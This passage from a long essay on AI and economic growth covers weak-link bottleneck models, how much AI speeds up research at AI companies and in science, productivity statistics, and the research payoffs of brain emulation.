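Automating a task saves almost nothing at first, because firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker improves little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have held back everything else.

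The 87 percent estimate falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. The estimate is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that a large share of growth depended on automation. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

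They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In one scenario, where AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had never sped up. Whether machines can eventually do every task or only 97 percent of them makes no visible difference for 75 years.

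In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones showed updated figures for this scenario in a May 2026 talk, with growth reaching 13 percent. The scenario starts from growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so it already departs from the path the economy has followed so far.

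### Could AI remove the weak links sooner?

Both scenarios use the past to set a limit on how fast the economy can grow. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because AI, unlike older machines, can learn many kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on. After that, σ would matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour.

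The two sides' estimates differ widely. If machines keep taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the human share will take about 170 years to fall from 19 percent to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year, roughly the pace in the computer industry, it will take 74 years. At 20 percent, it will take 15 years, which is still slower than Bayesian Investor expects.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) lists features that the model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Adding any of these features would probably speed up growth, though Coey concedes that listing them is much easier than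 building a model that includes them.

These replies are convincing for mental work. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress that now lets AI finish long software tasks. For physical work, the replies depend on good general-purpose robots arriving within a few years. Charles Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, more than twenty years ago, and the switch to them is still under way.

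Ems would remove the bottlenecks in mental work almost all at once, but physical tasks such as rewiring a building would still need a robot body. In Hanson's formal model, which yields 45 percent growth, machines also do people's physical work, and the fixed exponents imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and capital. If σ is instead 0.3 and robots lag, the gains from ems would be much smaller.

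Weak links may also mean that AI's harms arrive before its benefits. The benefits require progress on nearly every task, but as Jones points out, damage to a single link can be very costly. An AI system superhuman only at writing software could therefore still help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

Tasks that AI can't do can also hold back research. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that anyone predicting how much AI will speed up a field must estimate three quantities: the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the project.

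A simplified form of the model combines them. Let a be the share of a research budget that goes on tasks AI can take over, and k the number of times more AI achieves per dollar on those tasks. The strength of the bottlenecks again depends on σ. If σ is 1/2, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/√k)²

The square is there because a laboratory can spend its savings on more experiments when AI makes data analysis nearly free. This makes the speed-up larger than in the software calculation, where nobody changed jobs.

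Drug development and software show how much the gains depend on the share of the work that AI can do. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do the work that makes up 30 percent of the cost of developing a drug, such as choosing a target in the body, designing molecules and analysing data. The other 70 percent goes on laboratory work, manufacturing and trials with patients. In software, suppose AI can do the work that makes up 90 percent of the cost.

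| AI's advantage per dollar | Speed-up in drug development | Speed-up in software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 1.9 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 100 |

In drug development, AI delivers almost all of the gain possible from improving its abilities by the time it is a hundred times as good as the people it replaces. Having it take over another 30 percent of the budget would help far more than improving it further, raising the limit from 2 to 6. If bottlenecks are stronger, for example with a σ of 1/4, the limits in the bottom row fall to 1.6 for drugs and 22 for software.

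AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem that had taken people enormous effort, and its developers won a Nobel prize. But drug developers who know a protein's shape still have to find a compound that acts on the protein strongly enough without serious side effects, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) therefore expected AlphaFold to help with cancer drugs but not to make their discovery ten times as fast.

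Equipment and materials take up about a third of American research spending, and Benjamin Jones uses that share to calculate how much AI could speed up progress. If AI made all of the equipment infinitely productive but people kept their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the equipment's work, because telescopes and centrifuges are not software, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. If all of the equipment were infinitely productive and AI also automated a quarter of the human tasks equally well, progress would be 4 times as fast. Automating 90 percent of the human tasks would make it 225 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers do, even if it were infinitely productive at every task it performed.

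All these figures use a σ of 1/2, which comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's study of research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They compared teams whose members had different records of success and found that the weaker members mattered more than a simple average would suggest. This evidence is about people working with people, so it may not carry over exactly to people working with machines. Statistical software provides some support for applying it to machines. A computer does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

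The bottlenecks can also apply twice, first within each field and then when the fields' results combine in the economy. If research became 100 times as fast in software and twice as fast in medicine, and both mattered equally, the combined speed-up with a σ of 1/2 would be about fourfold. On the other hand, AI may be unusually good at automating the slow parts of the economy. Services such as law, insurance and medical diagnosis have been hard to automate with earlier machines, but they consist largely of mental work.

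Gains much smaller than a tenfold speed-up would still change a great deal. Benjamin Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent would make people about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with less than 15 times as rich at the old rate.

The main reply to these arguments, from Davidson and colleagues, is that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out how fast that is for AI research. Research capacity can grow no faster than the slower of two processes: the growth in effective computing power, and the loosening of the human bottleneck as AI learns new tasks. With a σ of 1/2, each halving of the human-only share raises the ceiling on research capacity fourfold, as in Benjamin Jones's model. The bottleneck would hardly slow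 a laboratory that automates half of its remaining human tasks every year, but a laboratory stuck at 70 percent automation would soon stop benefiting from better machines.

### Too many researchers at once

Benjamin Jones's model measures progress per dollar, but a cancer trial also takes time, because doctors must wait to see how long patients live. Standard growth models leave out such waits, so Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once.

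The reasoning about the second factory doesn't apply to research. If a company hires a second, identical team to do the same research, it only gets a worthless duplicate of the blueprint it already has.

Tools that divide up research and combine the results, which Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, raise the limit. Examples are a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents.

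A small example puts numbers on Trammell's three cases, which differ in how fast these tools improve. Suppose research gets twice as hard each time technology doubles, and that each doubling also allows four times as many machine researchers. The first doubling takes two years. What happens next depends on how many of the new researchers can do useful work:

| Growth in usable researchers per doubling of technology | Time for the next doubling | Outcome |
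|---|---|---|
| 4 times, as fast as their number | 1 year | Explosion after 4 years |
| 3 times | 16 months | Explosion after 6 years |
| 2 times | 2 years | Steady growth, no explosion |

Past growth rates are weak evidence of which row applies, because until now the shortage of researchers has probably mattered more than the difficulty of organising them. AI could quickly make organisation the bigger constraint. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a leading AI company has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands.

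Better tools can't eliminate all the waiting, because much of an AI training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier results. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make each run shorter. A company also can't avoid these sequential steps by trying every possible version of a model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion internal settings could only be on or off, storing every version would take a structure vastly larger than the observable universe.

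Ems would face the same waits, which would seem longer to fast ones. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years, unless the em's owner paused it during the experiment.

### Would different ems repeat each other less?

Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together once machines replace people, because copies can easily share what they know. But copies also tend to have the same hunches.

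A manager can easily keep a hundred copies from repeating each other's work by giving each a different assignment. Shared blind spots are harder to fix, because if one copy wrongly dismisses an approach as hopeless, the others probably will too, including the copy assigned to that approach.

For finding unusual ideas, the number of different people scanned could matter more than the number of copies. Suppose a researcher has a 5 percent chance of recognising a promising but odd idea. The chance that at least one of 100 researchers recognises it is over 99 percent if they judge independently, but still 5 percent if they are copies with identical judgement. With ten copies each of ten different people, it is about 40 percent.

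Ems of different people would therefore suffer less from this problem than copies of one AI system, at least at first. They would also grow more different as they learned, if the emulation included the plasticity of a real brain. But human researchers in the same field read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so they are not fully independent, and a team of ems would do somewhat worse than calculated.

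Competition might also take away much of this advantage. An owner who wants the most able chemist has a reason to copy one person thousands of times, and Hanson expects copies of a few people to dominate whole professions. The variety would survive only if owners noticed its value and paid for it. Makers of designed AI would also have to choose whether to pay for variety once they learned to make their systems more varied.

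### Nearby ideas and distant ones

Even a varied team has to choose what to work on. If new ideas come from combining old ones, as in the theory mentioned earlier, the team must also choose how closely related those old ideas should be. Thomas Edison, for example, developed domestic electric lighting by combining the light bulb with the idea of a supply network, like the pipes that brought gas to homes. Combining closely related ideas usually brings small improvements, while combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but sometimes leads to breakthroughs.

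People are finding it harder to combine ideas from distant fields. Benjamin Jones cites a study which found that researchers' work has less impact the further they move from their own field, and that this "pivot penalty" has grown since the 1970s. A language model is trained on some text from every field, so it might seem better suited to such work than an em.

Companies may not find it profitable to pursue everything AI makes possible. In Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci's *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, and raises it most for distant combinations. But it also helps a firm's rivals, so a better invention replaces the firm's own sooner. Inventions that combine distant ideas are especially vulnerable to this, because a breakthrough gives rivals more to build on.

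Under certain conditions, these forces lead firms to use AI to pursue more distant ideas while it does few research tasks, then return to nearby ones once it does many. The reversal happens because the threat of replacement becomes the stronger force. Growth may continue to rise even then, because small inventions arrive more often, but it can slow if firms retreat far enough. The economists also find conditions under which society would be better off with bolder research than firms choose.

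Bazzichi and colleagues describe two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the order of events is different. Weak AI encourages incremental work, because it is most useful in well-explored areas, and only very capable AI encourages novelty. The early evidence is also mixed. One study they review found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by almost 5 percent. Another found that AlphaFold2 shifted basic research towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

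So it is too early to say that AI favours nearby ideas in general. But the model of Bazzichi and colleagues points to a problem that comes from competition, so better technology wouldn't solve it. The problem would also affect companies that owned ems, but it would affect publicly funded laboratories less.

### What to measure

The pace of automation is probably the most useful number to track. A rough form of Jones and Tonetti's condition for explosive growth is:

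(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3 > 1

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage by which people improve at their own tasks, and 3 is the present growth rate of total output. With σ at 0.3, growth explodes if x is above 1.75. Their estimate for the past is 1.7, just below that threshold, and a small error in ChatGPT's answers would be enough to put the true figure above it. Near the threshold, the difference between explosive and ordinary growth would take generations to appear. If machines took over 4 percent or more of remaining tasks a year for several years, and this spread beyond software, it would be a much clearer sign of fast growth.

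The share of income that goes to machines is easier to observe. If AI gets cheaper and its share of income falls, as happened with computers, weak links are holding back the gains. If its share keeps rising while its price drops, AI is taking over new tasks faster than it is making old ones cheap. A rising share without a falling price would not show this, because a shortage of chips could also raise the share for a while.

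For research, Benjamin Jones suggests building tests around complete projects. One existing test, PaperBench, breaks the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 parts that examiners can grade separately, so researchers can see what share of the tasks AI can do and at what cost. They could then measure σ directly by giving some teams AI help with only certain parts and seeing how much the finished result improves. Ordinary test scores don't show σ because they average the answers, whereas a rocket with 98 percent of its parts working will still fail if the other 2 percent includes the engine.

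Hardly anyone has measured the limits on parallel work. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. If a thousand agents get little further than a hundred, the experimenters could improve the tools for dividing up the work and measure how much that raises the limit. The results would apply most directly to AI research. A similar experiment in drug development would take longer because it would depend on results from patients.

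## What AI has done to research and productivity so far

As of December 2026, there is evidence to compare with the growth models. AI systems have made remarkable discoveries, and AI companies have measured their own research in some detail. There is far less evidence for the later steps of the argument, in which other people become better off as a result.

### Four discoveries and who can use them

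In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. These results have little practical use outside mathematics yet. Engineers who design wings solve approximate versions of the equations on a grid, and the proofs do not make those approximations more accurate.

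AI has also overturned a long-held assumption in theoretical computer science. Researchers had assumed that when a program checks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, the number of steps must grow roughly as n². An internal Anthropic model found a method whose steps grow more slowly, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and strengthened it. The exponent is now 1.9992 instead of 2. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting any overhead, so programmers have no reason to switch. The result matters more to theorists, who had used this assumption, and a related one about shortest paths in networks, to argue that many other problems can't be solved faster. Those arguments have now lost their support.

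Google DeepMind's agents worked with human experts to find two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old method of encrypting and signing data (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). For outsiders, the main effect is the cost of having to replace any 1024-bit keys they still rely on. Standards bodies have recommended longer keys for over a decade, so many systems need no change.

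The biological discovery could turn out to be the most useful of the four. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence now used for gene editing. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeated sequences in 1987, but didn't show that they were part of an immune system until 2007 or turn that system into an editing tool until 2012. The first treatment based on it won approval in 2023.

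It is also unclear how much AI sped up these discoveries. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the enzyme result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the team there. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In both cases, people were already working on closely related ideas. If they would have published a result a year later, the gain from AI is that others can use it a year sooner.

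AI has had quicker practical effects where it produced a tool rather than a theorem. An older example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, whose free database of over 200 million predicted protein structures is open to biologists in every field. More recently, The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software OpenAI uses to serve its models. This cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent, so the same budget can run a quarter more AI. The saving went first to OpenAI, however, and becomes a spillover only if customers pay lower prices or competitors learn the method.

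### Research inside AI companies

Software research should show the effects of AI earliest, because AI can do many of its tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

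The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score used earlier to measure AI's capability. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times faster than before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

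Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same pace.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the present acceleration. Another possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and linked this to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A better method can speed up progress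 in this way whether people or AI invent it.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The precaution is sensible, but it keeps the knowledge most likely to speed up other companies' research inside one company, so the faster research has so far produced fewer spillovers than it might have.

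Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's reservations. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which mostly test narrow capabilities, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how often the company's agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. In October, agents working alone completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve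 models.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and those choices change as the agents improve. The rates could rise without better AI if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, or understate the improvement if researchers handed over more ambitious tasks. A completed task also doesn't necessarily matter to the project. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), says that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

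According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, and OpenAI's interviews with its researchers give a first, rough indication. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that in these interviews, researchers said the main ideas behind the company's two latest large models still came mostly from people. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who work on pretraining had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent,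 and one said the agent had suggested key insights.

### Twelve times as productive, or less than twice?

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers differ greatly, depending on what people measure:

| Measure | Compared with no AI or an earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | about 12 times |
| Code that Anthropic's staff add per day | 8 times |
| Anthropic's progress on its capability index | 1.9 times |
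| Value of agents implied by what OpenAI staff would give up | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's progress on its capability index | 1.2 times |

The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a person who works faster does not speed up a company by the same amount.

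More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, either. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried several economic models and found that writing eight times as much code implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming each new line was as useful as an old one. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

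The fourth figure comes from a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. If researchers partly repeat each other's work, losing 40 percent of them reduces output less, and the implied gain is smaller. With a λ of 0.5, each person is about 1.3 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but at least people had to weigh the agents against colleagues.

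The last figure comes from comparing OpenAI's 16.4 index points a year since August 2025 with Epoch AI's general trend of 14. The comparison is loose because OpenAI uses its own version of the index. Still, between May and October the typical OpenAI researcher's use of agents grew elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time every day. If this had sped up improvement in the finished models by anything like as much, the index would probably show it more clearly.

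These figures lead to very different conclusions about how close Anthropic is to self-sustaining improvement. To meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, Claude Opus 4.8 would have to multiply research effort nearly twelvefold compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest internal models would have to do more. If the Slack polls were right, Anthropic would be fairly close to the threshold. METR's judgement that AI accounts for about 80 percent of a doubling implies that AI has made progress only about 1.8 times as fast, far below the threshold.

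Controlled experiments would provide better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR recruited 57 developers for its second trial, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reported that the second trial's results had become unreliable because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were dropping out. The true speed-up could therefore be much higher than the measured one.

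*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures that don't require an experiment, such as how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Companies could report these figures confidentially, and governments could publish industry totals. This would avoid some of the secrecy that limits METR's report, but explaining why the figures are changing would still require access like METR's.

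### Scientists outside the AI companies

Most scientists don't have thousands of agents, and their experiments don't run on a computer. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

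The reported time savings are consistent with the growing backlog, because a chemist who saves a day a week on reading and data analysis can think of more compounds to try but has no more laboratory benches to test them on. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, which METR's first trial gives us reason to doubt. Two of the survey's three sponsors also sell AI, though the growing backlog is harder to dismiss as promotion.

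More output could also come with less exchange between scientists. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent. It also found that papers that build on the same piece of AI-assisted work cite each other 22 percent less than papers that build on other work. Scientists using AI seem to crowd around popular problems with plenty of data and to interact less with each other, which would weaken spillovers even while each scientist publishes more. But scientists who choose AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, and most of the papers are older than today's AI agents.

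One piece of early evidence was later discredited. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a trial of AI among more than a thousand scientists at a large company. According to the paper, scientists with AI discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and the company's new product prototypes rose by 17 percent. These results would have filled a gap in the evidence for spillovers, because they covered every stage from idea to product. Newspapers reported the paper widely and leading economists praised it. But in May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The company was anonymous, so readers could not check whether the trial had happened. METR's report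 is much more credible because we know which company METR studied and what kind of access it had, but readers still cannot see the data and have to trust the people who did.

### Productivity in the whole economy

If AI were already making the economy much more productive, the gain should show up in output per hour of work. US output per hour rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3 percent.

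Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The timing gives little reason to credit AI with the difference, because the faster period began three years before the release of ChatGPT, and growth over the past year, when AI improved most, was no higher than the average for the period. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so a boom in building data centres can raise it even if companies haven't found better ways to produce things.

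Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect a fall if machines were taking over new tasks faster than they were lowering the cost of tasks they already did. But the share had already fallen a long way before generative AI, and it also falls when companies make larger profits.

Two forecasts from 2024 give us something to compare these figures with. Acemoglu derived the low forecast mentioned earlier in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's work, and that about 23 percent of this would be worth automating within ten years. That makes 4.6 percent of all work. From early experiments with chatbots and similar tools, he took an average saving of 27 percent on labour, or about 15 percent of total costs. The gain in total factor productivity is then:

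0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.7 percent over ten years

This comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but drew on other studies, which suggested that companies would automate more tasks and save more on each. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. They also calculated that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it raised growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it raised growth as much as computers did in America around 2000.

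Nobody can yet tell from productivity statistics who was right. The Bureau's latest revision raised its growth figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, a change ten times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu forecast. If productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, a boost of 0.68 points would take about nine years to stand out clearly, and one of 0.07 points would take about 800 years. The statistics could eventually show that Acemoglu's forecast was too low, but they could never confirm it.

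There is better evidence on the forecast's inputs. The experiments behind the 27 percent saving tested AI that could help with a letter or a short program, whereas today's agents can handle much longer tasks. If all the exposed work became worth automating at the same saving, Acemoglu's formula would give a productivity gain of 3.1 percent over ten years rather than 0.7 percent. His figure therefore looks too low, although more capable AI raises productivity only where companies use it.

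### What the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts count only savings on existing work, so they leave out new inventions. Acemoglu left them out because he didn't expect AI's effect on science to matter much within ten years. Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that the omission could make their figures too low.

The scientists' survey gives a rough sense of how much this matters. If AI saves scientists seven hours a week, so that they do 47 hours of work in 40, they can do about 17 percent more research. If all researchers save as much and the added research is as good as the rest, then with returns to research of 0.32, technology eventually becomes about 5 percent more advanced. Most of the gain takes decades to arrive, but with the same assumptions as in the earlier table on added researchers, technology is already 0.9 to 1.7 percent more advanced after ten years, which is more than Acemoglu's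 entire estimate.

This calculation is probably too optimistic for the next ten years. Scientists may overestimate the hours they save, and a hypothesis does not raise productivity while it waits to be tested. The calculation also ignores the delay between research and products. But the omitted effect is clearly not negligible compared with an estimate of 0.7 percent, and it would grow if AI began to run experiments as well as suggest them.

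### Why large gains in the laboratory can coexist with small ones outside it

Part of the explanation is that AI companies are small relative to the economy. If an industry that produced 0.5 percent of national output doubled its productivity, total output would rise only once, by about 0.5 percent. Any further increase has to come from other industries using its products, and weak links limit how much those industries gain.

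Businesses also have to change how they work before they benefit from AI. A hospital that buys an AI system must connect it to patient records, retrain staff and decide who checks its advice. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that statistics count the hours people spend on these changes but mostly miss the value of what they build, such as better procedures and new skills. Measured productivity can therefore dip at first and rise later, when those procedures and skills increase output. This may be happening now, but weak productivity could also mean that AI has no benefits to deliver, so the explanation deserves little weight unless productivity later rises.

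Some of the most impressive results never appear in economic statistics. A mathematical proof that anyone can read for free has no price, so it adds to GDP only through what people later sell with its help. The average dollar spent on research in America takes about six and a half years to begin producing such a return. With that delay, a typical discovery from the autumn of 2026 would begin to affect productivity in 2033.

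## What brain emulation research yields along the way

No emulated mind exists yet, so emulation has produced nothing comparable to AI's discoveries of 2026. Its benefits so far come from the research, as partial brain models, microscopes and software for tracing nerve cells. Only part of the credit belongs to emulation, because most of the people who develop these models and tools have other goals, such as treating epilepsy.

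### Experiments on a model instead of an animal

Suppose researchers have a thousand ideas for stopping seizures in mice, 20 of which would work, but can test only ten in animals. If they choose at random, they will probably find nothing. Now suppose they first try all thousand on a computer model of a mouse's brain, where 16 of the 20 good ideas and 98 of the 980 bad ones appear to work. About one in seven of these ideas will work in real mice, so testing ten of them should turn up one or two treatments. In SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience*, the Stanford neuroscientist Andreas Tolias describes this approach of running many experiments on a model, then testing the most promising ones in a real brain.

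A poor model would hardly help. If it passed 10 of the good ideas and 392 of the bad ones, only one in 40 of those it passed would work, compared with one in 50 without a model. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts the effect of interfering with a brain.

In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced one of the largest detailed brain models so far. It covers a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of several hundred compartments and tracks the electrical signals through them. According to GeekWire, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, which is fast for a model this detailed.

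The Allen Institute hopes that scientists will use such models to study how seizures spread in epilepsy and how damage spreads in Alzheimer's disease. The models suit epilepsy much better because a 30-second seizure would take only 16 minutes to simulate. Alzheimer's-like damage in mice develops over months, and simulating six months of brain activity would take 16 years. Researchers could remove some connections by hand and simulate the next few seconds, but the simulation wouldn't show how the damage spreads because they would have chosen where to put it.

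The model also leaves out plasticity, so its connections can't adapt to damage as a living brain's would. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that it lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond. Many psychiatric drugs act on neuromodulators, so the present model can't be used to test those drugs.

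Arkhipov thinks Fugaku could run a model of a whole monkey brain, but warns that a model that runs is not necessarily complete or accurate. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as a human brain has, but a simulator of that size will have little medical use until scientists collect the brain measurements it needs. The Brighter Side News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review, led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which concludes that models of individual patients are also limited mainly by how completely and how often scientists can measure a living brain.

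### Models that predict a brain without copying it

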